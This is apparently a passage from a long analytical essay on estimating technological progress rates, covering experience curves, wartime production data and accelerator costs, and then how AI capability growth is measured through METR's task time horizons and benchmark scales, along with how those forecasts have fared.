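The error can be as large as the whole estimated effect. Suppose experience has no effect on costs (b = 0), costs fall by 4% a year for other reasons, demand would grow by 6% a year at constant prices, and each 1% fall in price raises demand by another 1%. Production then grows by about 10% a year, and the fitted exponent is w = 0.04/0.10 = 0.4. An analyst would conclude that every doubling of production cuts costs by 24%. If a government paid to double production on this basis, the extra production would not reduce costs.

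Adding a time trend to the regression to separate the effects of experience and time usually gives unstable estimates, because the two rise together so closely. In Nordhaus's data, adding the trend changed some estimates of learning more than tenfold. Separating the effects requires demand that doesn't depend on price and production that doesn't grow exponentially.

### Learning in wartime

American military production in the Second World War came close to meeting both requirements. Defence spending rose almost 30-fold between 1940 and 1942, and the armed forces ordered what they needed to fight. A review board wrote in 1943 that "the criterion is not low costs but victory". Production then levelled off or fell as needs changed. Ford began making its M-20 armoured car in May 1943 and reached 400 a month by September. It had cut output sharply by the following spring, but the hours of labour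 per car kept falling throughout.

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer assembled three datasets. The first has 152 monthly series of labour per unit for ships, aircraft and vehicles. The second has an early and a late unit cost for each of 523 products, mostly from a formerly classified handbook that Greenwald found in the US National Archives. The third has price indices for contracts placed by branches of the War Department. The table gives the main estimates, first without the time trend and then with it.

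| Data | Cost reduction per doubling of experience, no time trend | With time trend | Share of cost decline due to time trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour per unit | 16% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs | 7% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 12% | 7% | 54% |

Leaving out time makes the learning exponent nearly 80% too large for unit costs and contract prices, which is the bias Nordhaus described. The published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), keeps the overall conclusion that experience and outside progress mattered about equally.

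The evidence that both effects exist is stronger than the evidence for an even split. Experience and time were still fairly closely correlated, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.86. In the regression for contract prices, which has only seven series, neither effect is statistically significant. The split also depends on how much experience manufacturers had before the war, which Lafond and colleagues had to estimate. For aircraft, they assumed that prewar production was a fifth of wartime production. They report that no plausible change to such assumptions would raise the share due to time above about 70%.

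"Experience" does not identify what people learned or how. It could include research or new machinery, which factories were installing quickly. One earlier study of the wartime Liberty ships found that better equipment explained much of what others had attributed to learning. The time trend is also hard to interpret. For labour per unit, it is more than 20% a year, which is far too fast for ordinary background progress and may partly reflect the war effort itself. Wartime factories also mostly made fixed designs in large numbers, whereas solar panels and chips improve through new designs.

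If the two causes contributed equally to the fall in solar prices, the third row of the earlier table would change. With constant yearly output, the price after ten years would be 42, compared with 30 under Moore's law and 58 under Wright's.

### Deriving the rate from the design

A more ambitious kind of model tries to predict the rate itself from how a technology is built. McNerney and colleagues extend the example of random tries to a product with many linked components. If each change affects the costs of d components, including the one that engineers set out to change, and has to lower their total, cost falls in the long run with the number of tries as

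cost ∝ t^(−1/(γd))

where γ is the difficulty of improving a single component.

The exponent depends on d because success becomes much rarer when several costs have to fall together. Suppose γ = 1 and each component is already down to a tenth of its maximum cost. A random change succeeds one time in 10 if it affects one component, but only about one time in 220 if it affects three. Doubling the number of tries cuts costs by 50% when d is 1 and by 21% when d is 3. The 21% is close to the 20% that studies of Wright's law often report. The total number of components affects how long the early phase lasts, but not the long-run exponent.

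In real designs, some components have more connections than others. A component can become cheaper when engineers change it or another component that affects it, and the least connected of these determines how fast it improves. The slowest component eventually accounts for most of the cost and sets the pace for the whole product. Costs fall in rare, large jumps if one component improves much more slowly than the rest, and more steadily if several are equally slow.

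McNerney and colleagues checked these predictions against 50,000 simulations of each of three small designs, and the long-run slopes matched. This confirms the mathematics but does not test the model on real products. They propose comparing engineers' charts of how components depend on each other with past rates of improvement, but nobody has a separate measure of γ, or of how many improvements engineers have tried. The model predicts how cost falls with effort, so it implies exponential progress over time only if effort grows exponentially.

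*Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* tries to derive exponential growth directly. Inventors draw on a shared pool of ideas and combine them in pairs. In each period every idea gets one chance, on average, to combine with another, and each attempt succeeds with probability P. A pool of N ideas allows N/2 attempts, so it grows to N(1 + P/2), and its growth rate is

K = ln(1 + P/2)

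With P = 0.25, K is 0.118 per period, and a simulation gave 0.116. A technology's growth rate is K × A/d, where d is the number of connections and A measures how strongly performance responds to a design change, such as making a part smaller. Because K is the same for every technology, differences in A/d have to account for the 21-fold gap between the rates for optical communication and electric motors.

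This explanation of exponential growth has the same weakness as Shiltsev's. A pool that grows by a constant percentage per period grows exponentially by definition. The model gives a reason for the percentage, but it assumes that the chance of success stays constant and that inventors make more attempts as the pool grows. With a fixed number of attempts per period, the pool would grow linearly. The full model also requires science to keep supplying basic new ideas, because the possible combinations of old ones run out.

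Its claim that interactions between components slow progress is easier to test. Basnet and Magee (2017) tested it in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement* by choosing six keywords that signal such interactions and counting them in the patents of 27 domains. An earlier version, *Dependence of technological improvement on artifact interactions*, reports a correlation of 0.56 (p = 0.002) between a domain's growth rate and the inverse of its keyword count.

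This is the kind of evidence that Shiltsev's account lacks, since the keyword counts don't come from the progress curves. But it is only a correlation, and a count of six keywords is a rough measure of how a machine works. The correlation of 0.56 accounts for 31% of the variance in growth rates. The centrality of patents is a better predictor of a new technology's rate, accounting for 64% of the variance in a similar group of domains, but it has a much less direct connection to engineering and so explains less about why rates differ.

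### Steady growth from growing inputs

In several of these models, progress stays exponential only if effort keeps growing. Chips appear to be an example. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues estimated in 2020 that doubling the density of chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Transistor counts had kept growing by roughly 35% a year, so the number of researchers needed to sustain that rate had grown by 6 or 7% a year. If progress is proportional to the number of researchers, a team the size of the one in the early 1970s would now double chip density only about every 36 years.

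A plot of transistor counts doesn't show the 18-fold increase in research staff behind the growth. The plot would look the same if the number of researchers had stayed constant, but the growth would then be easier to sustain, because it wouldn't depend on increasing the research staff 18-fold every few decades, which no industry can do forever.

Particle accelerators show what happens when an input stops growing, and there the input is money. Shiltsev (2014), in *A Phenomenological Cost Model for High Energy Particle Accelerators*, collected the costs of 17 large machines, some built and some only planned, and converted them to 2014 dollars under the same accounting rules. He then fitted a formula for the total cost in billions of dollars:

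cost = 2·√(L/10 km) + β·√(E/1 TeV) + 2·√(P/100 MW)

L is the length of the tunnels, E is the energy and P is the electric power the site uses. The coefficient β depends on the technology and is 2 for superconducting magnets. The formula matches the 17 costs to within about 30%. The square roots are partly a simplification, because the best fit for the cost of electrical infrastructure was closer to a straight line.

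For a proposed 100 TeV proton collider with 100 km of tunnel and 400 MW of power, the three terms are $6.3 billion, $20 billion and $4 billion, which add up to about $30 billion. Shiltsev estimated that the world could afford about $10 billion, a third of what it spends on particle physics in a decade at about $3 billion a year.

In this formula, the cost of magnets and related equipment rises with the square root of energy, so ten times the energy costs only 3.2 times as much. But the old trend required ten times the energy every decade. Not counting the tunnel, the equipment would cost $7.5 billion for a machine with the LHC's design energy of 14 TeV, $24 billion for one with ten times that energy, and $75 billion for one with 100 times, which is the world's entire particle physics budget for 25 years.

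A $10 billion budget wouldn't even pay for a new LHC. The formula gives a cost of about $12 billion for building a machine with the LHC's tunnel length and power use from scratch. CERN spent less partly because it already had the tunnel and the smaller accelerators that feed the main ring.

Much of the earlier growth in energy had depended on a roughly million-fold rise in spending per machine. A second rise of that size would take spending per machine from a few billion dollars to a few quadrillion, many times what the world economy produces in a year. Cheaper technology could still raise energies, and Shiltsev's formula doesn't cover methods not yet developed. But the formula shows that the old trend could not continue with known technology and a roughly constant budget, however well the fit matched past energies.

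### Forecasting without a cause

A forecaster can reasonably reply that a fitted rate doesn't need to explain progress if it forecasts well. Farmer and Lafond's random-walk model predicted how large its errors would be in hindcasts, without any information about causes. A line fitted to past costs includes the combined effect of production, research and budgets, so if all three keep growing as they have, the forecaster doesn't need to know how much each contributes.

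Adding causes can make a forecast worse. Wright's law predicts cost from production, so it requires a production forecast, and any error in that forecast carries over to the predicted cost. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* concludes that Moore's law is simpler and almost as accurate when production keeps growing as before. For solar modules, the two laws gave nearly identical forecasts and similar error ranges.

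The reply is sound for that case, but the evidence for it comes almost entirely from technologies whose production was growing exponentially. Good hindcasts therefore don't show that Moore's law would hold if production stopped. They also don't show what a government subsidy would achieve, because a subsidy is meant to change the conditions under which the line was fitted. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* stresses that the correlation between cost and cumulative production is well established but the causal link is not.

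A forecaster who prefers the simple line can still check its assumptions. The solar estimates come from a period when cumulative production grew by 0.318 a year. At that pace it would increase 24-fold in ten years and almost 580-fold in 20. If experience accounts for even half of the fall in solar prices, extending the price line by 20 years also assumes that manufacturers will make and sell several hundred times as many modules as the world has produced so far.

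## How growth rates are fitted to AI capabilities

AI ability has no established unit of measurement, unlike beam energy, transistor counts and prices. Test scores are useful only for a short time, because they stop at 100% and new models often reach the top of a test within a few years or even months. Researchers therefore have to build a scale before they can fit a growth rate, and the scale introduces its own errors and assumptions.

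The best-known scale comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) rates each model by the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do them. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it has a 50% success rate. The model itself usually finishes much faster than a person would.

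### From passes and failures to a time horizon

The study used 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Sixty-six were single steps that took 1 to 30 seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. Most of the rest took people between a minute and 30 hours. One nine-minute task was to fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation, and one eight-hour task was to speed up a tool for testing share-trading strategies by a factor of 30. Skilled professionals made more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of its successful attempts. METR's researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks for which they had no usable human times.

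Each model then tried each task about eight times, and METR scored every attempt as a pass or a failure. In the first stage of the analysis, a logistic regression fits a curve to each model's results:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β · log₂(h/t)))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the model's time horizon and β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and p is 50%. The average β is about 0.6, so doubling the length of a task divides the odds of success by e^0.6, or 1.8. A model with a two-hour horizon and this β would have the following chances of success.

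| Task length | 15 min | 30 min | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 86% | 77% | 65% | 50% | 35% | 23% |

The same curve reaches 80% at 24 minutes, a fifth of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues similarly found that 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

A model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of the same length, so a 50% horizon doesn't imply a 50% chance on every task of that length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of a little over two hours. Of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

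### From time horizons to a doubling time

In the second stage, an ordinary regression fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizons against the models' release dates. The slope gives the doubling time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the first stage does not use release dates. The exponential growth is therefore a finding rather than an assumption of the method.

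The horizon rose 3,300-fold, from 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in February 2019, to 110 minutes for o3, released in April 2025. These two points alone give a doubling time of 193 days, while the regression through all the leading models gives 207 days. The 2024 models alone give a much shorter doubling time, and METR's later estimates, which include newer models and a revised set of tasks, are shorter still.

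| Tasks | Models released | Doubling time (days) | C (years) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 paper | 2019 to early 2025 | 207 | 0.82 | 3.4-fold |
| 2025 paper | 2024 | 143 | 0.56 | 5.9-fold |
| Original set, more models | from 2019 | 196 | 0.77 | 3.6-fold |
| Original set, more models | from 2023 | 165 | 0.65 | 4.6-fold |
| Revised set | from 2023 | 131 | 0.52 | 6.9-fold |
| Original set, more models | from 2024 | 109 | 0.43 | 10-fold |
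| Revised set | from 2024 | 89 | 0.35 | 17-fold |

For the full period, the 95% confidence interval was 166 to 240 days. Kwa and colleagues calculated it by repeatedly resampling the tasks and the attempts, so it accounts for chance in which tasks they used, but not for a change in the trend. They had little confidence in the faster recent rate because it came from only seven leading models in 2024 and early 2025, although o3 was significantly above the long-run line.

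METR was more confident in the slope, which sets the doubling time, than in any single model's horizon. A batch of unusually easy hour-long tasks would raise all the models' horizons by a similar factor and hardly change the slope. The choice of people to time has a similar effect. When METR tested fixes to its own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. Using the staff's times would make all the horizons much shorter, but the doubling time would change only if the ratio between contractor and staff times differed between short and long tasks.

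Task lengths in SWE-bench Verified, another set of software problems, were estimated for engineers who already knew the code. Compared with contractors' times, these estimates were probably low by a larger factor for the easiest problems than for harder ones. This lowers the time horizons of weak models more than those of strong ones, which makes the fitted line steeper. The doubling time was about 70 days, roughly half the 143 days on METR's own tasks.

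Kwa and colleagues extrapolated the trend to estimate when AI would reach a time horizon of one month, or 167 working hours. Their central estimate was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide, while the faster recent trend gave a date of 2027. The interval excluded most of their uncertainty, which was about whether the trend would change and whether the tasks resembled real work.

### Few long tasks and many estimated times

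As models improve, the estimates depend more on the longest tasks, which are the hardest to make and to time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a revised set of 228 tasks, up from 170. The new set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had human times for only five of them and estimated the rest.

The estimated growth rate rose when METR changed its tasks. The estimate for the first GPT-4 fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes. Over the 877 days between their releases, the implied doubling time fell from 187 to 148 days. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty and therefore measure a slightly different trend.

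In January 2026, METR also published a note on the method's limits by Thomas Kwa, one of the paper's main authors. Kwa stressed that individual horizon estimates are imprecise. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours, and Kwa had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Averaging human times with the arithmetic mean instead of the geometric mean would also make tasks about 25% longer.

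The tasks are also tidier than most work. They are self-contained, need little background knowledge and have a clear definition of success. METR mostly writes tasks that current models can't do but that models might manage in a year or two, which could bias the selection. So a two-hour horizon doesn't mean people can hand all their two-hour jobs to a model.

Kwa still stood by the long-run doubling time of six to seven months. The task lengths span a roughly 10,000-fold range, so moderate errors in them can't change the long-run trend much. But Kwa passed on a warning from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that if METR systematically misjudges the length of long tasks, it could be wrong about how much progress sped up in 2025.

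The recent slope is more vulnerable to errors in estimated task length. Suppose the measured horizon rises from one hour to 16 hours, which is four doublings, but the "16-hour" tasks really take eight hours. The true rise is then three doublings, and the doubling time is 119 days instead of the measured 89. In a series that starts at two seconds, the same error removes one of nearly 15 doublings, so the measured doubling time is only 7% too short.

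The leading models' time horizons may be overstated because the task lengths used to calculate them are noisy. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the statistician Alex Barry finds that 80% of single human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. With that much noise, the tasks listed as longest are disproportionately ones whose lengths are overestimated. Barry's attempt to correct for this lowered the leading models' horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. A 30% cut to the newest model's horizon is about half a doubling, or more than six weeks of progress if horizons double every 89 days.

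The shape of the logistic curve can cause a model's estimated time horizon to fall when its results improve. The curve for a capable model has a failure rate near zero on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there make the whole curve flatter. When Barry altered the results for Claude Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the curve could now drop more steeply and crossed 50% at a shorter task length. Leaving out the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the total, lowered the same model's horizon to about seven hours. Most of these changes stay within METR's confidence intervals, which typically extend a factor of two in each direction.

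*How to game the METR plot*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that progress in 2025 fell between one and four hours, where the original set had only 14 tasks. A developer could also raise its score, perhaps without meaning to, by training on similar material, because the topics of the tasks were public. More long tasks would help with both problems, but models have been improving faster than METR can write them. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the enlarged set as nearly saturated, and METR now warns on its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

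### Testing for a common rate within AI

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applies the method to nine existing benchmarks, or standard tests, to check whether AI progresses at the same rate in other kinds of work. Where results for separate tasks or difficulty levels were available, METR estimated both the horizon h and β. Many benchmarks publish only an overall percentage, which isn't enough to determine both, so METR assumed that β was 0.6 and looked for the horizon that would produce the published score.

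| Domain | Time horizon, early 2025 | Doubling time | C (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics, science questions | 50–200 minutes | 2–6 months | 0.24–0.72 |
| Operating a computer or website | 40–100 times shorter | similar | similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | measured differently | about 20 months | 2.4 |

Growth was exponential or slightly faster in every domain where METR could measure it, which is some evidence that the growth curves share a shape, but there is much less evidence that they share a rate. A doubling time of two months means 64-fold growth in a year, six months means fourfold, and 20 months means 1.5-fold. A forecaster who applied the software rate to self-driving would have been wrong by a large factor within a year.

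The differences are also uncertain, and METR calls any single benchmark's result fairly noisy. On one programming benchmark, LiveCodeBench, METR had enough detail to estimate β, which was well above 0.6. Assuming 0.6 there would have made progress look faster than it was. *BRIDGE* (2026), which proposes a way to predict human task times from models' results, criticises the cross-domain estimates for relying on benchmark-specific rules of thumb and strong assumptions about the tasks. The domains are also mostly ones in which AI does well, and METR notes that they leave out the main skills of managers and nurses.

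Time horizons don't make sense in some domains. For questions about videos, METR's only measure of task length was the length of the video, which hardly affects the question's difficulty. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating that decline would give it a time horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, which is a poor measure of its ability. METR therefore excludes a benchmark if, for most models, doubling the task length divides the odds of success by less than 1.28.

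### Joining many benchmarks on one scale

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built a scale that doesn't use human time. Their method resembles item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. It gives each model a capability A and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and predicts the model's score as

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(A − D)))

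A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Models tested on more than one benchmark let us place the benchmarks on a common scale. Suppose a model scores 88% on an easy test and 12% on a hard one, and both tests have a slope of 1. Its capability is then two units above the easy test's difficulty and two units below the hard test's, so the tests are four units apart. We can then place a weak model tested only on the easy test and a strong model tested only on the hard one on the same scale.

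Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covered about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They estimated the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by least squares. The data don't determine the scale's zero point or unit, so they set the WinoGrande benchmark's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. The estimates again don't use release dates.

On this scale, the capability of the leading models rose in a roughly straight line, by 0.55 units a year (95% interval: 0.45 to 0.67). That is about the gap between GPT-4.5 (2.09) and GPT-5 (2.65).

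To test the trend, Ho and colleagues extended the line from the start of September 2024 and compared it with the following year's results. The forecast was slightly too low. Every model that later raised the record was a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The first of these appeared that month, and Ho and colleagues deliberately chose the date as the worst one for their method. The small error is encouraging, but this is one forecast over one year, whereas Farmer and Lafond ran thousands of hindcasts.

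A search for a break in the trend found one in April 2024, when the slope rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. The ratio of 1.95 fell just short of the doubling set as the threshold. On simulated data with no acceleration, the same search raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. METR's trend also seems to steepen in 2024, but the two series share many models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent findings.

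### Linear on one scale, exponential on another

Ho and colleagues compared their capability scores with METR's horizons for the models that had both. The relationship was close (R² = 0.85):

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69A − 4.58)

Adding a fixed amount to A therefore multiplies the horizon by a fixed factor. The table starts at GPT-4's score of 1.60 and adds 0.55 each year. Its third column adds 10 to each of these scores. The higher scores would fit the benchmark results equally well if every difficulty also rose by 10.

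| Year | Capability score | Score plus 10 | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | 11.60 | 4 minutes |
| 1 | 2.15 | 12.15 | 29 minutes |
| 2 | 2.70 | 12.70 | 3.6 hours |
| 3 | 3.25 | 13.25 | 28 hours |
| C from first and last values | 4.2 years | 23 years | 0.49 years |

All three columns describe the same progress, but an AI progress constant exists only relative to a particular measure. In the horizon column, growth is exponential with C = 0.49 years, or a doubling about every four months. In the score columns, growth is linear, so it has no progress constant. Applying the formula anyway gives the values of 4.2 and 23 years, which differ only because the zero point is arbitrary.

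Human time is also not a perfectly even scale for measuring AI progress. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 26 models and let the data determine how difficulty for AI rises with task length, instead of assuming that it rises linearly with the logarithm of time. The relationship was nearly linear overall but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 therefore took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains and cover the same distance on METR's plot.

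They also calculated an ability score for each model without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996), more closely than their own improved horizon estimates did. METR's line may therefore track a general ability score that is merely labeled in minutes.

Comparisons between AI and other technologies are hard to interpret because their growth rates describe different quantities. METR measures the length of tasks that a model completes half the time, and in November 2026 it put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or C = 0.43 years. Shiltsev's constant for the output of the most powerful lasers is 3.3 years. By these figures, AI appears to progress nearly eight times as fast as lasers.

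There is no basis for equating a tenfold increase in task length with a tenfold increase in laser power. If AI were measured by its odds of success on a task of fixed length, C would be 0.50 years with METR's average β. If it were measured on the capability scale, C would not exist. Tesla's self-driving software, with C = 2.4 years, would rank close to lasers. The periods covered also differ greatly, as they did for AI prices. It makes more sense to compare AI's performance on the same tasks in different years.

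### Four curves through the same data

Even on a single scale, the data may not determine the shape of the curve. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) fitted a Bayesian version of the item-response model to METR's revised data. Unlike METR, Moss estimated the horizons and the trend together and allowed tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. Moss also allowed ability to follow a straight line over time, a quadratic curve, a power law or a curve that levels off. If ability follows a straight line, the time horizon grows exponentially.

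All four fits predicted held-out results about equally well, but their forecasts differed much more than the fits themselves did. The straight-line fit gave a doubling time of 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1), or C = 0.52 years.

| Curve for ability | One-month horizon, mean date | 125-year horizon, mean date | 95% interval for 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 | June 2031 – October 2033 |
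| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 | December 2028 – January 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 | July 2028 – March 2032 |
| Levelling off | almost never | almost never | – |

Moss uses a horizon of 125 years as the threshold for AI that can automate coding, a figure taken from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Growing from one month to 125 years is a 1,500-fold increase, or 10.6 doublings. This takes 46 months on the straight line, at a steady 4.3 months per doubling, and 25 months on the quadratic, at an average of 2.4. Moss concludes that the forecaster's prior beliefs determine the result. Kwa's note gives a similar example from the AI Futures Project's own model, in which changing a single setting for how sharply growth accelerates can move the arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

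Moss acknowledges in the post that the intervals are too narrow, because the model treats the human task times as exact. Kwa replied that METR's data go back to 2019 and that a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law would probably fit the whole period best. When Moss refitted the curves to all the data, they still fitted about equally well, but none of the smooth curves matched a visible bend around 2024. Moss preferred to leave out the older models, which removes the bend but also most of the evidence about the long-run rate.

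A second disagreement concerned 80% horizons, which Moss thought METR had estimated to be about ten times too long. Tasks of the same length can vary widely in difficulty. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty, but half the tasks of that length are much easier, with a 99% chance of success, and half are much harder, with a 17% chance. Its overall success rate is then only 58%. This problem doesn't affect 50% horizons, because the higher success rate on easier tasks offsets the lower rate on harder ones.

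Moss had assumed that METR calculates success on the average task. Kwa and Barry replied that METR fits its curve to every task, so its result is already closer to the overall rate. Moss withdrew the claim but doubted that METR's result matched the overall rate. Barry suspected that Moss's model treated errors in the estimated task lengths as real differences in difficulty. Barry's own Bayesian model gave recent leading models 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, while Moss's were several times shorter. In Moss's forecasts, the choice between the two definitions changes the 125-year date by 10 to 20 months, less than the choice of curve does.

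### The case for an S-curve

METR rejects a logistic trend because it sees no sign of a slowdown, and because early data barely constrain the curve's ceiling. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) dispute the first reason. They fitted an S-curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to one released in November 2025. The fitted inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and starts to slow down, was 6 June 2025, before the newest of those models was released.

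A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. METR originally estimated between 90 and 110 minutes for leading models released around June 2025, so the fitted ceiling must have been a little over three hours. Ge and colleagues did not offer the curve as a forecast. Within weeks of their paper, METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 exceeded that ceiling.

The early inflection point found by Ge and colleagues depends on how they measured error. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so an error of a given percentage counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in the horizon itself. Overstating GPT-2's two-second horizon by a factor of 100 is then an error of about three minutes. Missing a 173-minute horizon by 10% is an error of 17 minutes, which counts almost 30 times as much after squaring. The last few models therefore determine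 nearly the whole curve.

Their main argument rests on a model of what drives progress. They split ability into the part that comes from a base model, trained on large amounts of data, and the part that comes from later training in reasoning:

h = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

The reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning training. The two parts are multiplied because reasoning needs a strong base model and makes that model more useful. Each part follows its own S-curve. In the fit, base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, two months after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and reasoning was projected to pass its own in June 2026. On this account, gains from base models were slowing when reasoning arrived and kept the total rising.

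Ge and colleagues also prove that a product of S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points grows exponentially at first. Its growth rate then falls as each component levels off, and growth ends after the last one. Exponential growth continues only if new components keep arriving. Growth can only slow down in this simplified version, so it doesn't explain why METR's trend became steeper in 2024. The fitted model can allow for the steepening because reasoning enters as a component partway through.

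The split gives the forecast a mechanism, which a line through the horizons lacks, but there is little independent evidence for the split. Ge and colleagues know which models had reasoning training, but they estimate the two S-curves from the same horizons the curves are supposed to explain. They have no separate measure of base ability, and they say the multiplication still needs validation.

They compare five curves by their mean squared error on the horizons.

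| Curve | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 |
| Base and reasoning, both S-curves | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Base and reasoning, both flexible splines | 512 |
| Base and reasoning, both exponentials | 2,875 |

The errors in the table can't be used to rank the shapes, because only the single S-curve was fitted to minimise them. METR minimised error in the logarithm, and Ge and colleagues fitted the three split models to the passes and failures on individual tasks. In the bottom row, the model with two exponentials has an error more than eight times that of the single exponential. If both had been fitted to minimise this error, the larger model's error could not have been higher, because a single exponential is the special case in which reasoning contributes nothing.

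Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, that they tested every curve on the data used to fit it, and that their split models have more parameters than METR's line. They present a plateau as a plausible alternative and accept that continued exponential growth is plausible too. A later version, a position paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, has the firmer title *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, although they still say in the abstract that they are not making a rigorous forecast.

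The split model and METR's exponential give similar time horizons until about July 2026. After that, the exponential keeps rising, while the split model levels off unless there is another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning.

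## How extrapolated AI trends have fared

METR published its first time-horizon trend in March 2025, so the fitted line can now be compared with 20 months of later results. The latest paper, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks double about every 3.6 months, and that the best public models reach 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

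### The time-horizon line after 20 months

The longest horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. Growing from one hour to 27 in 20 months takes log₂ 27, or 4.75, doublings, one every 4.2 months. The table starts each line at one hour and extends it by the same 20 months. Ge and colleagues fitted the S-curve in early 2026, and it has its own ceiling.

| Forecast | Doubling time | Horizon in November 2026 |
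|---|---|---|
| Line through models since 2019 | 207 days | 8 hours |
| 95% interval for that line | 166–240 days | 6–13 hours |
| Line through 2024 models only | 143 days | 19 hours |
| Single S-curve | levels off | just over 3 hours |
| Measured, new tasks | – | up to 27 hours |

The long-run line's forecast was too low by a factor of 3.5. The actual result was far outside its 95% interval, which did not allow for a change in the growth rate. The line through the 2024 models gave a much better forecast, although Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in it. At the LHC, by contrast, the rate from a short recent window gave a far worse forecast than the usual rate for established colliders.

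The S-curve's ceiling was too low by a factor of about eight. In the split model by Ge and colleagues, progress levelled off after about July 2026 unless there was another breakthrough. Continued fast growth in November is evidence against this forecast, but four months is a short period over which to test it.

METR's change of tasks makes all these comparisons less exact. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, GPT-5's measured horizon rose by 55%, although the model was the same. If the newest tasks also inflated the 27-hour figure by 55%, the true rise would be 4.1 doublings, or one every 4.9 months. But the new tasks could also have lowered the figure. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives horizons for two models released in between.

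| Starting point | Horizon | Months until November 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model, March 2025 | 1 hour | 20 | 4.2 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 5 hours | 12 | 4.9 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12 hours | 9.5 | 8.1 months |

A line through these points would show progress slowing sharply in 2026, but the slowdown may not be real. At 3.6 months per doubling, a 12-hour horizon in February should have grown to 75 hours by November. Error in the February estimate could explain much of the gap, but to explain all of it, the true February horizon would have to be 4.3 hours, just below the 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The same model may also have a shorter horizon on the new tasks than on the old ones. Or growth may have slowed, with the 3.6-month doubling time partly reflecting earlier models. Separating these explanations requires scores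 for old and new models on the same tasks.

Within one set of tasks, the growth rate is more reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. One possible bias remains untested. If more skilled people attempted the harder tasks, METR's times for those tasks are too short, and horizons have grown faster than its trend line shows.

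The uneven scale that Nguyen and Fithian found doesn't explain the recent growth either. By March 2025, the leading models had passed the nearly flat stretch, which ends at 30 minutes. That stretch made earlier progress look faster, so correcting for it would make the recent acceleration larger.

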